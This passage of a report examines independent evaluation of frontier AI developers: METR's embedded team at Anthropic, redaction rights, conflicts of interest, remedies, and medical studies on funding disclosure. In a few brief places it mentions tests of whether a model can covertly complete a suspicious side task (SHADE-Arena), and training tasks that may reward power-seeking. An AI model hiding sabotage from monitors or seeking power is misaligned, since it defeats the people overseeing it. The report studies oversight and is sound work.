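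The veto weakens the evidence from good reviews if the evaluator tones down its criticism to get published. If the evaluator turns 30% of its bad reviews into good ones, unsafe models get good reviews 51% of the time and safe ones 93%. The ratio between those rates falls to about 1.8, and a reader who began at 50% ends up 65% confident that the model is safe instead of 75%. The lack of redactions in October therefore can't prove that the veto had no influence, but METR's criticism in that review was harsher than one would expect from an evaluator that was toning it down.

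Letting companies withdraw without disclosure creates a similar problem. Readers of the Frontier Risk Report know that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part to the end, but they cannot tell from that list whether a fifth company started and then left.

Under the October terms, Anthropic gave up its veto over the embedded team's work. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that Anthropic can still demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may criticise a redaction publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This is an improvement, because a company that makes an unreasonable redaction now risks a public complaint from its evaluator.

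The narrow categories did not apply to everything METR published afterwards. Three weeks later, in METR's assessment of how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, the company could redact any non-public information, which let it remove much of METR's best evidence. METR could still share its broadest conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers should therefore check the terms for each report instead of relying on the general announcement.

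Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, because good evidence about what speeds up AI research is also what a competitor would most like to have. An honest company might therefore cut the most convincing parts of such a report. Readers still have to rely on METR's judgement, with little means of checking it. This is a bigger problem because METR says much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

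An evaluator can help readers by judging whether redactions are justified. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) does this for five passages that Anthropic cut from its report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic labelled four of the cuts as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although the company could have released part of one with little downside. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but they know much more than they would from the redactions alone.

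### The case against METR

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", named METR as an example, and compared the plan to regulators' practice of placing supervisors inside banks. In September 2026, after that promise, Gyges objected that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and able to stay only as long as Anthropic wants it there.

Gyges puts most weight on personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR, and that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack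 is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended.

These ties could make METR lenient, but other pressures push it towards alarm. METR describes its mission as giving the world early warning that humanity could lose control of AI, which gives it some reason to find things to warn about. Critics have also pointed to links between people at METR and effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe. It is hard to say which pressure is stronger, so it makes sense to treat METR's conclusions as less certain without assuming they err in one direction.

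Gyges says that METR has about 35 employees, of whom only a tiny fraction evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. The fraction may be larger, since METR's website lists 27 technical staff. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team embedded at Anthropic has six people, who can't read much of what Anthropic's models do. If each of them read 200 transcripts a day, they would need about 1,100 years to read the 481 million that Anthropic scanned for break-ins. They will have to sample the transcripts and search them with AI, and they may have to rely on tools and records that Anthropic supplies.

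Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, who works for the government and has legal authority. Gyges is right about this, so the comparison with banking makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is. METR has described its own role more modestly, at least in the past. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it denied having audited GPT-4 or Claude, called its work on them informal pilots, and said it had not meant to claim to be providing "meaningful oversight or accountability".

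Still, "no meaningful check" goes too far, because an evaluator without legal powers can publish. The October terms, which Anthropic announced a month after Gyges's article, protect METR's ability to do so, and METR has used that ability to criticize Anthropic's monitoring and the company's judgement about its warning threshold. METR had little to gain from annoying a company whose cooperation it needs. Its criticisms of Anthropic should therefore get close to full weight, as a developer's admissions against its own interest do, and most of the discount should apply to its reassurances.

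### What deeper access costs

The embedded team has company laptops, desks in Anthropic's offices, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment staff. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. People with this access can notice things a company would not think to put in a report.

METR's work on Opus 4.6 shows how much even private correspondence can change an evaluator's conclusions. METR had a significant objection about whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded a model for seeking power. Anthropic then shared more results from its scans of those tasks, saying that the scans had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had done a basic check of those. After this exchange, METR reduced its objection to a minor one.

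Anthropic also told METR about flaws in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without being noticed. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected errors. Someone who had read only the public risk report could not have made either adjustment.

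An evaluator with so much to lose may become reluctant to use what it finds. METR is unusually open about this in its Frontier Risk Report. It says its work relies on strong relationships with companies, which affected the project's design and smaller decisions, such as how hard to resist redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Leaving out weak and irrelevant claims is good editing, but it creates a bias if the evaluator is stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones. Readers can't check for this because they can't see the claims METR dropped.

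An embedded evaluator may be reluctant to report problems, but its extra access can outweigh that. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a serious hidden problem. An evaluator with ordinary access would find it 20% of the time and always report it, while an embedded one would find it 60% of the time but might not report it. The embedded evaluator is more useful as long as it reports more than a third of the problems it finds.

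| Evaluator that reports no serious problem (invented figures) | Remaining chance of a problem |
|---|---|
| Ordinary access, reports everything it finds | 8.2% |
| Embedded, reports everything it finds | 4.3% |
| Embedded, reports 80% of what it finds | 5.5% |
| Embedded, reports a third of what it finds | 8.2% |

On these figures, embedding an evaluator is worthwhile unless the evaluator becomes very timid. The bigger risk is that readers will assume they are getting the full benefit of the evaluator's access, even though it has become somewhat less willing to speak up.

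Access also creates a security risk, since attackers could steal a developer's secrets from any organisation that holds them. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer could reasonably consider such incidents when deciding how much to share.

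### Evidence instead of verdicts

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks evaluators should ask for less trust. Cotra considers developers' safety claims so vague that it is premature to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" them. In Cotra's view, we lack concrete evidence about whether people could lose control of AI and what companies are doing to prevent it. Outside investigators should produce that evidence as scientists do, by forming hypotheses and finding creative ways to test them, and should publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgement on hard questions.

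If evaluators published their evidence and methods, it would be easier to judge their work. If METR published only a verdict of "low risk", outsiders would have no good way to tell a thorough investigation from a lenient one. With the evidence and methods, other scientists could see whether the conclusion followed, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a lenient evaluator.

Cotra expects other benefits too. Detailed public reports may be the main way competitors learn safety methods from one another, because sharing them privately is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the industry could also help set standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than a company's staff from moving fast, so they might balance safety and speed differently.

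This answers Gyges better than a promise that METR's staff are impartial, because a reader can check a published transcript without knowing who the investigator's friends are. It works less well for evidence that the investigator left out. Evaluators, like developers, choose what to look for and what to publish, and Cotra accepts that limited staff and the need to protect company secrets rule out complete openness. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had an appendix on its methods but did not include its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader of that report could interpret the events about as well as she can.

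The November assessment fell far short of that standard because Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. Cotra's approach therefore depends on developers accepting narrower rights to redact, at least for evidence about danger. Where they refuse, it would help if outsiders could repeat the tests. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the embedded team that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

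### Remedies and what they cost

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four assurance levels that would at least let readers see how thorough an outside evaluation was. They range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Stating the level would distinguish a few days of testing from a long investigation, since both now count as "third-party evaluation". The higher levels would require much more staff and time, and much greater exposure of secrets. METR's embedded team has some of the continuous access that the upper levels call for, but a company could probably deceive a team of six that relies on the company's own laptops and records.

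Pooled funding would keep an evaluator's income from depending on pleasing the firm it checks. Developers could contribute to a common fund, which would choose an evaluator for each company and pay a fixed fee. A similar scheme worked in Gujarat, but a regulator backed it. If contributions were voluntary, the largest developers could threaten to leave, and they would have influence over whoever ran the fund. The fund would also need enough expertise to choose evaluators well, because random assignment is risky when only a few organisations know how to do the work.

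Cooling-off periods address personal ties. An evaluator could keep recent employees of a company away from any assessment of it for a year or two, and could bar its own staff from taking a job there right after reviewing it. US law already has a similar rule for accountants: a firm generally can't audit a company if one of the company's top financial officers worked for the firm on the company's audit within the past year. Such rules would have bigger drawbacks in AI. Companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to testing models. Someone who left Anthropic a year ago would also know much less about its current systems. Disclosure is an easier alternative. METR promises to reveal any conflicts that it can't remove, and Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science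 Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes that organisation's policy. But disclosure leaves the tie in place, and the reader has to work out how much it matters.

Government testers don't need a developer's money, and the UK's AI Security Institute has shown that they can find serious problems. They still need access to unreleased models, which companies can refuse unless the law requires them to grant it. A government may also want its own country's companies to succeed, or may be in dispute with one of them. Official and private evaluators sometimes have financial ties too. The AI Security Institute is one of METR's funders, and METR does paid work for the European Union's AI Office, so agreement between METR and either body is slightly weaker evidence than it looks.

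The US government has mostly left the matter to the companies. A White House official told Curi that the leading developers should reach a consensus on what they want, adding that "these people are not 12-year-olds". Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models, much as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Some people doubt that such fierce competitors would agree, and a company reviewing a rival's model might learn as much about the rival's technology as about the model's safety.

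### What developers have promised

Most promises to give outsiders access are voluntary. Anthropic says it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge doesn't oblige a company to let anyone repeat a particular test, which is what a reader would most like to see when a developer reports a reassuring score. OpenAI has proposed a voluntary system for reporting incidents, in which outside auditors would examine the more complex cases. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that what companies are doing is good but depends only on their goodwill, which he doesn't think is enough.

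Developers' own safety frameworks are not much stronger. In December 2025, SaferAI researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. These scores cover whole frameworks, so a company could score higher or lower on outside testing alone.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models for the gravest risks, alongside their own testing. They may skip the independent testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if they search early for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception could be important while so few organisations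 can do the work.

Signing the code is optional, although the EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on these companies whether or not they sign. The code also calls for additional tests, but these don't have to repeat the developer's own. A company could have an outsider run a different test, leave its own published score unchecked, and still comply fully.

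## Does saying who ran a test change how far people believe it?

Readers can discount a result because of who produced it only if they know who did. Several groups therefore want anyone who publishes an AI test result to state who ran the test. For nearly 30 years, medical journals have asked authors to disclose their financial interests. In experiments on how readers react to such disclosures, some readers discounted the research heavily, while others hardly reacted.

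### A label for every result

Each record in Every Eval Ever, a shared database of AI test results, has an evaluator-relationship field. The field is set to "first party" if the model's developer ran the test, "third party" if an independent organisation did, or "self" if the people who submitted the record did. Batzner and colleagues, who built the database, included the field because the incentives behind a result can affect how trustworthy it is. A separate entry records whether the result came directly from a test run or from a document such as a paper or a leaderboard.

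The Evaluation Cards website presents these records to readers. Reuel and colleagues, who designed it, list the field's third value as "collaborative" instead of "self". The default view, for readers without technical training, shows who reported the score in a plain sentence. The site also flags whether more than one party has reported a result for the same model and test.

One of their examples is a record from April 2026. The company Writer tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on GPQA Diamond, the science test that Epoch AI used to check developers' scores. The record lists Writer, its test software, the copy of the questions it used and a score of 0.8434 (167 correct answers out of 198). The evaluator-relationship field is marked "third party", so readers of the site can see that the score did not come from Moonshot.

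The "third party" label is correct and useful, but it doesn't mean the tester is disinterested. Writer, which tested Kimi, builds competing language models, and it counts as a third party only because the label describes the tester's relationship to the model being tested. Writer had no obvious reason to inflate Kimi's score, though a rival might not try very hard to get the best out of the model. If Writer also submitted the record, "self" would have been an equally correct label, but even less informative.

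### What the label leaves out

Readers can't tell from the label who paid for a test, what access the developer provided, or whether the developer could cut the report. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and METR's assessment of how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research would both count as collaborative, although SecureBio published its own account and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. Accenture's work inside Anthropic, which Anthropic pays for, would also count as collaborative. In a database with only the labels "first party", "third party" and "self", all three would probably appear as third-party results, alongside tests by people who have never dealt with the developer.

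Such a broad category does little to help a reader choose between results. Evaluation Cards lists 27 first-party and 186 third-party results for GPT-5. For some tests, including FrontierMath, it lists only first-party results, but outside scores may exist that haven't reached the database. One may well exist for FrontierMath, since Epoch AI runs that test itself.

Separate fields for payment, access and redaction rights would be more informative if contributors filled them in, but they often leave existing fields blank. About 98% of the results in Every Eval Ever don't identify the service that ran the model, although the database has a field for it.

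The relationship is also self-reported, which Reuel and colleagues list as the main limitation of this part of their system. Every Eval Ever's software checks that a record has the required fields and that each contains a permitted value, so a developer could label its own result "third party" and pass. Maintainers can correct or retract a false record, but only if somebody notices it. Honest mistakes are also likely. About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, which probably didn't run the tests. Someone has to work out from each paper who did, and a paper introducing a new model often contains the developer's scores for its own model, its scores for rivals' models and scores copied from elsewhere.

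Medical researchers' own reports of their ties often seem incomplete. *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research* (Dunn, Coiera and colleagues, 2016) reviews studies in which conflicts of interest went undisclosed in 43% to 69% of articles. The studies used different definitions, so the range is only a rough guide. In the United States, outsiders can check some of these disclosures against a public database of drug companies' payments to about 546,000 physicians. AI has no comparable record of what developers pay or give their evaluators.

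The label saying who ran a test can also disappear when others report the result. Dunn and colleagues cite a study of 425 newspaper articles about the 2009–10 flu pandemic, only three of which mentioned the competing interests of the academics they quoted. A news story or sales presentation could just as easily repeat a score from a system card without its "first party" label.

### What people say they want

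Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people for Evaluation Cards between February and April 2026 (10 according to other passages in the paper), including government agency staff, engineers and company evaluators. All the policy interviewees raised the question of who had reported a result. They also said policymakers have little time to piece together technical details, which is why the site's default view uses plain sentences. One interviewee called the time this saved "huge".

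This is good evidence that some professional readers want the label, but weak evidence about how it affects their beliefs. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own networks and acknowledge that they may have missed critical views. Their published questions cover what people need and what they think of the site, but none involves judging the same score with and without the label. When the paper came out, the researchers had not yet done the systematic user testing they planned.

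Official guidance also claims more for disclosure than the evidence supports. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department, recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with a model's developer. It says that this can be critical to building trust, and that it helps readers judge possible biases and decide whether they need further independent tests, but it cites no experiment in support. Building trust and helping readers judge bias can also conflict, since a disclosure that alerts readers to a bias should make them trust that result less.

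### Experiments with doctors

In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) tested a disclosure much like the ones in medical journals. They sent Dutch psychiatrists a one-page summary of an invented trial of a new antipsychotic, without telling them what the experiment was about. In half of the summaries, a note at the bottom said that a drug company had funded the trial, and the second author was a consultant for the company. The other half mentioned no company. The researchers also varied the result, so that the new drug either beat an established one or worked no better and had important side effects.

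The 393 psychiatrists in the analysis rated the trial's credibility at 4.64 out of 10 on average when they saw the disclosure and 4.76 when they didn't. The 0.12 difference could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 0.47 to a rise of 0.28, so the disclosure probably didn't have a large average effect on these readers.

The psychiatrists' credibility ratings depended more on whether the trial's result was favourable than on whether they knew a company had funded it. They gave the favourable trial 4.29 and the unfavourable one 5.10. Company funding should have made them more suspicious of the favourable result than of the unfavourable one, but Tijdink and colleagues found no sign that knowing about the funding widened the gap.

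When asked afterwards whether a drug company can influence a study's results, these readers rated their agreement at 8.0 out of 10 on average. Those who agreed most strongly were no more likely to mark down the trial with the disclosure.

French family doctors reacted in much the same way. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, used summaries of 75 real drug trials, all with company funding and favourable conclusions. They removed the names of the drugs and authors, randomly split 354 doctors into three equal groups, and gave each doctor one summary. Confidence in the conclusions averaged 3.6 out of 10 among doctors who saw no disclosure, 3.8 among those who saw the funder's name, and 3.2 among those who saw both the funder's name and the authors' ties to it. None of the differences was statistically significant.

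The researchers designed this trial to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, or about 1.3 points, so it could have missed a smaller one. The full disclosure may have had some effect. Doctors who saw it rated the benefit of the treatment 0.8 points lower than those who saw no disclosure, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

People reacted much more strongly to a disclosure that was much more alarming. Lacasse and Leo (2011), in *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, gave 50 doctors, nurses and other clinicians at an American hospital one of two accounts of an invented study of an antidepressant for children. In one, the professor presenting the study had government funding and took no money from industry. In the other, the professor received about $100,000 a year from the drug's maker, and an uncredited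 medical writer had written the paper.

Credibility scores averaged 24.2 out of 35 for the first account and 14.7 for the second. Lacasse and Leo estimate the difference at 11 points and describe it as 31%, which is its share of the maximum score. The second account's average was 39% lower than the first's. None of the physicians who read the second account said they would recommend the drug.

This was a small study at one hospital, and both authors had an interest in the result because they belonged to Healthy Skepticism, an organisation that campaigns against misleading drug promotion. But the gap was about 1.4 standard deviations, nearly three times what the French trial was designed to detect. The French trial would almost certainly have detected an effect that large, so the difference between the two studies' results is probably not just chance.

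The best-known experiment tested whether good methods protect a company's trial from suspicion. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, who published it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012, gave 269 American physicians summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* explains that the trials had high, medium or low methodological rigour, and that the summary named a large drug company as the funder, named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or didn't mention funding. Across the three drugs, this made 27 versions, and each physician read three.

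The physicians recognised the better methods and trusted those trials more. They also trusted company-funded trials less, and Kesselheim said they marked down industry-funded research "similarly for high-quality studies and low-quality studies" (Medical Xpress, 2012). They trusted NIH-funded trials most, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, so a funding label can raise readers' confidence as well as lower it.

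### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Readers | What the disclosure said | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tijdink and colleagues | 393 Dutch psychiatrists, one summary each | A company funded the trial and employed an author as a consultant | None detected |
| Buffel du Vaure and colleagues | 354 French family doctors, one summary each | The funder, or the funder and the authors' ties to it | No large effect |
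| Lacasse and Leo | 50 clinicians at one US hospital, one account each | Large personal payments and a hidden author | Large drop |
| Kesselheim and colleagues | 269 US physicians, three summaries each | A company funded the trial, NIH did, or nothing | Drop for company funding, whatever the methods |

The results likely differ in part because some conflicts were more severe than others. A hidden author suggests deliberate deception, while a research grant is routine. The prominence of the disclosure probably mattered too, since Lacasse and Leo's readers learned about the payments before they read about the study, whereas the French doctors saw the disclosure after the conclusions. A "first party" label at the top of a page might therefore have more effect than the same words in an appendix, though none of these experiments varied only the position of the disclosure.

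Kesselheim's physicians also had unusually good reason to pay attention to funding. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) says they knew that the trials were invented and that the experiment was about funding disclosure. Each of them also saw different kinds of funding in turn, which invites comparison. The Dutch and French doctors read a single summary and didn't know what the researchers were looking for. Someone who reads one system card is in a similar position to those doctors, while someone who sees first-party and third-party scores side by side on a site is closer to Kesselheim's physicians.

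Credibility ratings also varied with the reader's background. Among the Dutch psychiatrists, those with research experience rated the trial's credibility 0.6 points lower than the others did, whichever version they saw. Those who had recently met a drug company's sales representative rated it about 0.6 points higher. Both differences were about five times as large as the effect of the disclosure, though their exact size is uncertain because the analysis was exploratory. Even so, the same label may well affect a safety researcher and a corporate buyer differently.

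A disclosure may also only confirm what readers had already assumed. Psychiatrists know that companies usually pay for trials of new drugs, so they may have discounted the trial even when it didn't mention a funder. That would explain why they barely reacted to the disclosure despite being so wary of company influence.

The invented safety test from earlier in the report shows how large this effect could be. A pass raised a reader's confidence from 50% to 75% if the tester had made a single attempt, but only to 60% if a developer could pick the result from three attempts. If readers aren't told who ran the test, how confident they should be depends on who they think probably ran it.

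| Reader's guess that the developer ran an unlabelled test (invented figures) | Confidence before seeing the label | Change if the label says "developer" | Change if the label says "independent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | Down 11 points | Up 4 points |
| 80% | 63% | Down 2 points | Up 12 points |

A "first party" label should therefore have little effect on suspicious readers, who have already applied most of the discount. Their small reaction doesn't show that they trust developers. A label that identifies a truly independent test is more useful to these readers, so it matters that "third party" means what they think it means.

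### How disclosure can backfire

Disclosure can change the behaviour of the person who discloses. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in a 2005 experiment in which advisers helped other people guess the value of coins in a jar. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were higher. These advisers suggested higher values when the guessers knew about this incentive than when they didn't, and the guessers didn't correct for the difference enough.

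The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the scepticism they expected. They may also have felt freer to exaggerate once the other person had fair warning. Dunn and colleagues suggest that medical researchers may also compensate for a disclosure by presenting their findings more favourably.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an adviser with a secret incentive overstates a value by 10 points and the reader believes it. Once the incentive is disclosed, the adviser overstates the value by 16 points and the reader subtracts 4. The reader is more sceptical but ends up 12 points too high instead of 10. Disclosure backfires whenever it increases the exaggeration more than the correction.

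AI developers have less room to do this with a benchmark score that outsiders can check than with an overall conclusion such as "low risk". In the coin experiment, nobody checked the advisers' suggestions before the other person used them, but METR's questions led Anthropic to correct part of its first sabotage report. Disclosure is probably safer when the company also expects someone to examine the claim.

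Readers may also react to a disclosure in the wrong way. Dunn and colleagues note that it can make some readers trust the material more, perhaps because candour suggests honesty, and make others dismiss the material. Dismissing everything with a company's name on it would discard much evidence, because companies wholly or partly fund nearly half of all clinical trials, and AI developers run many safety tests that outsiders can't.

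Reuel and colleagues worry about a related misuse of Evaluation Cards. The site scores how completely a test is documented, and a developer could present a high score as proof that the test was good. They chose not to award grades or passes, but they admit they can't fully prevent this. A "third party" label could be misused in the same way. A company could advertise that an outsider tested its model without mentioning that the company chose the outsider, paid for the work and could remove parts of the report.

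### Whether belief moves by the right amount

An experiment can show that a label changes people's beliefs without showing that it makes those beliefs more accurate. Kesselheim's team was concerned that physicians had discounted even large, well-designed trials. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health-law centre at Harvard, quotes the team's view that a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant of its credibility".

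The physicians had a reasonable defence, though, because a summary can show that a trial was large and blinded but not whether the company left other trials unpublished. The Incidental Economist argues that if such hidden problems are more common in company-funded research, it is rational to trust that research less, although it's unclear by how much. Oostrom later found that selective publication explains most of the sponsorship effect, which supports this argument because good methods in a published trial can't correct for the unpublished ones.

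None of the four experiments can show how large the penalty should have been, because a credibility rating has no correct answer. If the Dutch psychiatrists had lowered their ratings by 2 points instead of 0.12, nobody could say whether that was too much. The laboratory game with coloured balls did have a correct answer, so the researchers could tell that receivers discounted too little.

Some AI results can also be checked directly, and they show that developers' own scores can need very different corrections. Seven developers' scores on GPQA Diamond differed from Epoch AI's by about 1 point on average. A reader who subtracted 10 points from every developer's score would have missed Epoch's figures by about 9 points on average, much further off than if they had made no correction. But on RE-Bench, METR's score for Claude Sonnet 3.6 was more than twice Anthropic's, so a reader who accepted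 Anthropic's score would have badly underestimated the model.

The RE-Bench example also shows that general distrust isn't enough, because a reader who marks the score down because of a "first party" label would move even further from METR's figure. A label could help by indicating which result would suit the developer, but neither Every Eval Ever nor Evaluation Cards describes a field for that.

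### A trial with AI safety results

These four experiments all used medical research, and AI safety results differ in ways that could matter. Readers of a system card already know who published it, and the disclosure usually concerns who ran the test rather than who paid for it. The closest medical parallel may be an earlier experiment that Lacasse and Leo describe, in which *BMJ* readers found an article less believable when its authors worked for a drug company.

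A trial could first measure whether saying who ran a test changes what readers believe. Researchers would write a short report of an invented safety test and randomly assign each reader one of four versions. The first would not say who ran the test, and the second would say that the developer did. The third would name an outside evaluator that relied on the developer for access and let it redact the report, and the fourth would name an outside evaluator with no such ties. Half the readers of each version would see a reassuring result and half an alarming one, to show whether knowing who ran the test matters more when the news is good. Readers would estimate the probability that the model could cause a specified kind of harm, which is easier to interpret than a rating out of 10.

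The trial would have to be large. The French experiment needed 118 readers per group to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. Detecting a difference half that size takes about four times as many, or roughly 1,900 readers across four groups, and testing whether labels matter more for good news would take even more. Few people evaluate AI models for a living, so most of the readers would have to be civil servants, journalists, corporate buyers and others who use evaluation results. Giving each person several reports would reduce the number needed, but readers who saw the label change between reports might guess the trial's purpose, which the physicians in Kesselheim's study knew.

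A second experiment could measure whether labels saying who ran a test make readers' beliefs more accurate. Researchers would collect real tests that both a developer and an independent evaluator had run on the same model with similar settings. Readers would see one of the two scores and predict the other, earning more for accurate predictions. The researchers would randomly decide whether to show the true label. Readers who saw it would predict more accurately if it helped, but could predict less accurately if it only made them suspicious. Some readers could also see who paid for the test, what access the developer gave and what it could redact, to test whether those details are worth the extra space.

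Finding enough suitable tests would be difficult. Many of the paired results in Evaluation Cards lack the settings needed to tell whether the two scores are comparable. Pairs of safety results are rarer, and some are well known because their scores disagreed so badly. An experiment that used only those pairs would reward readers for distrusting developers too much, so the researchers would need to choose pairs before seeing how large the gaps are.
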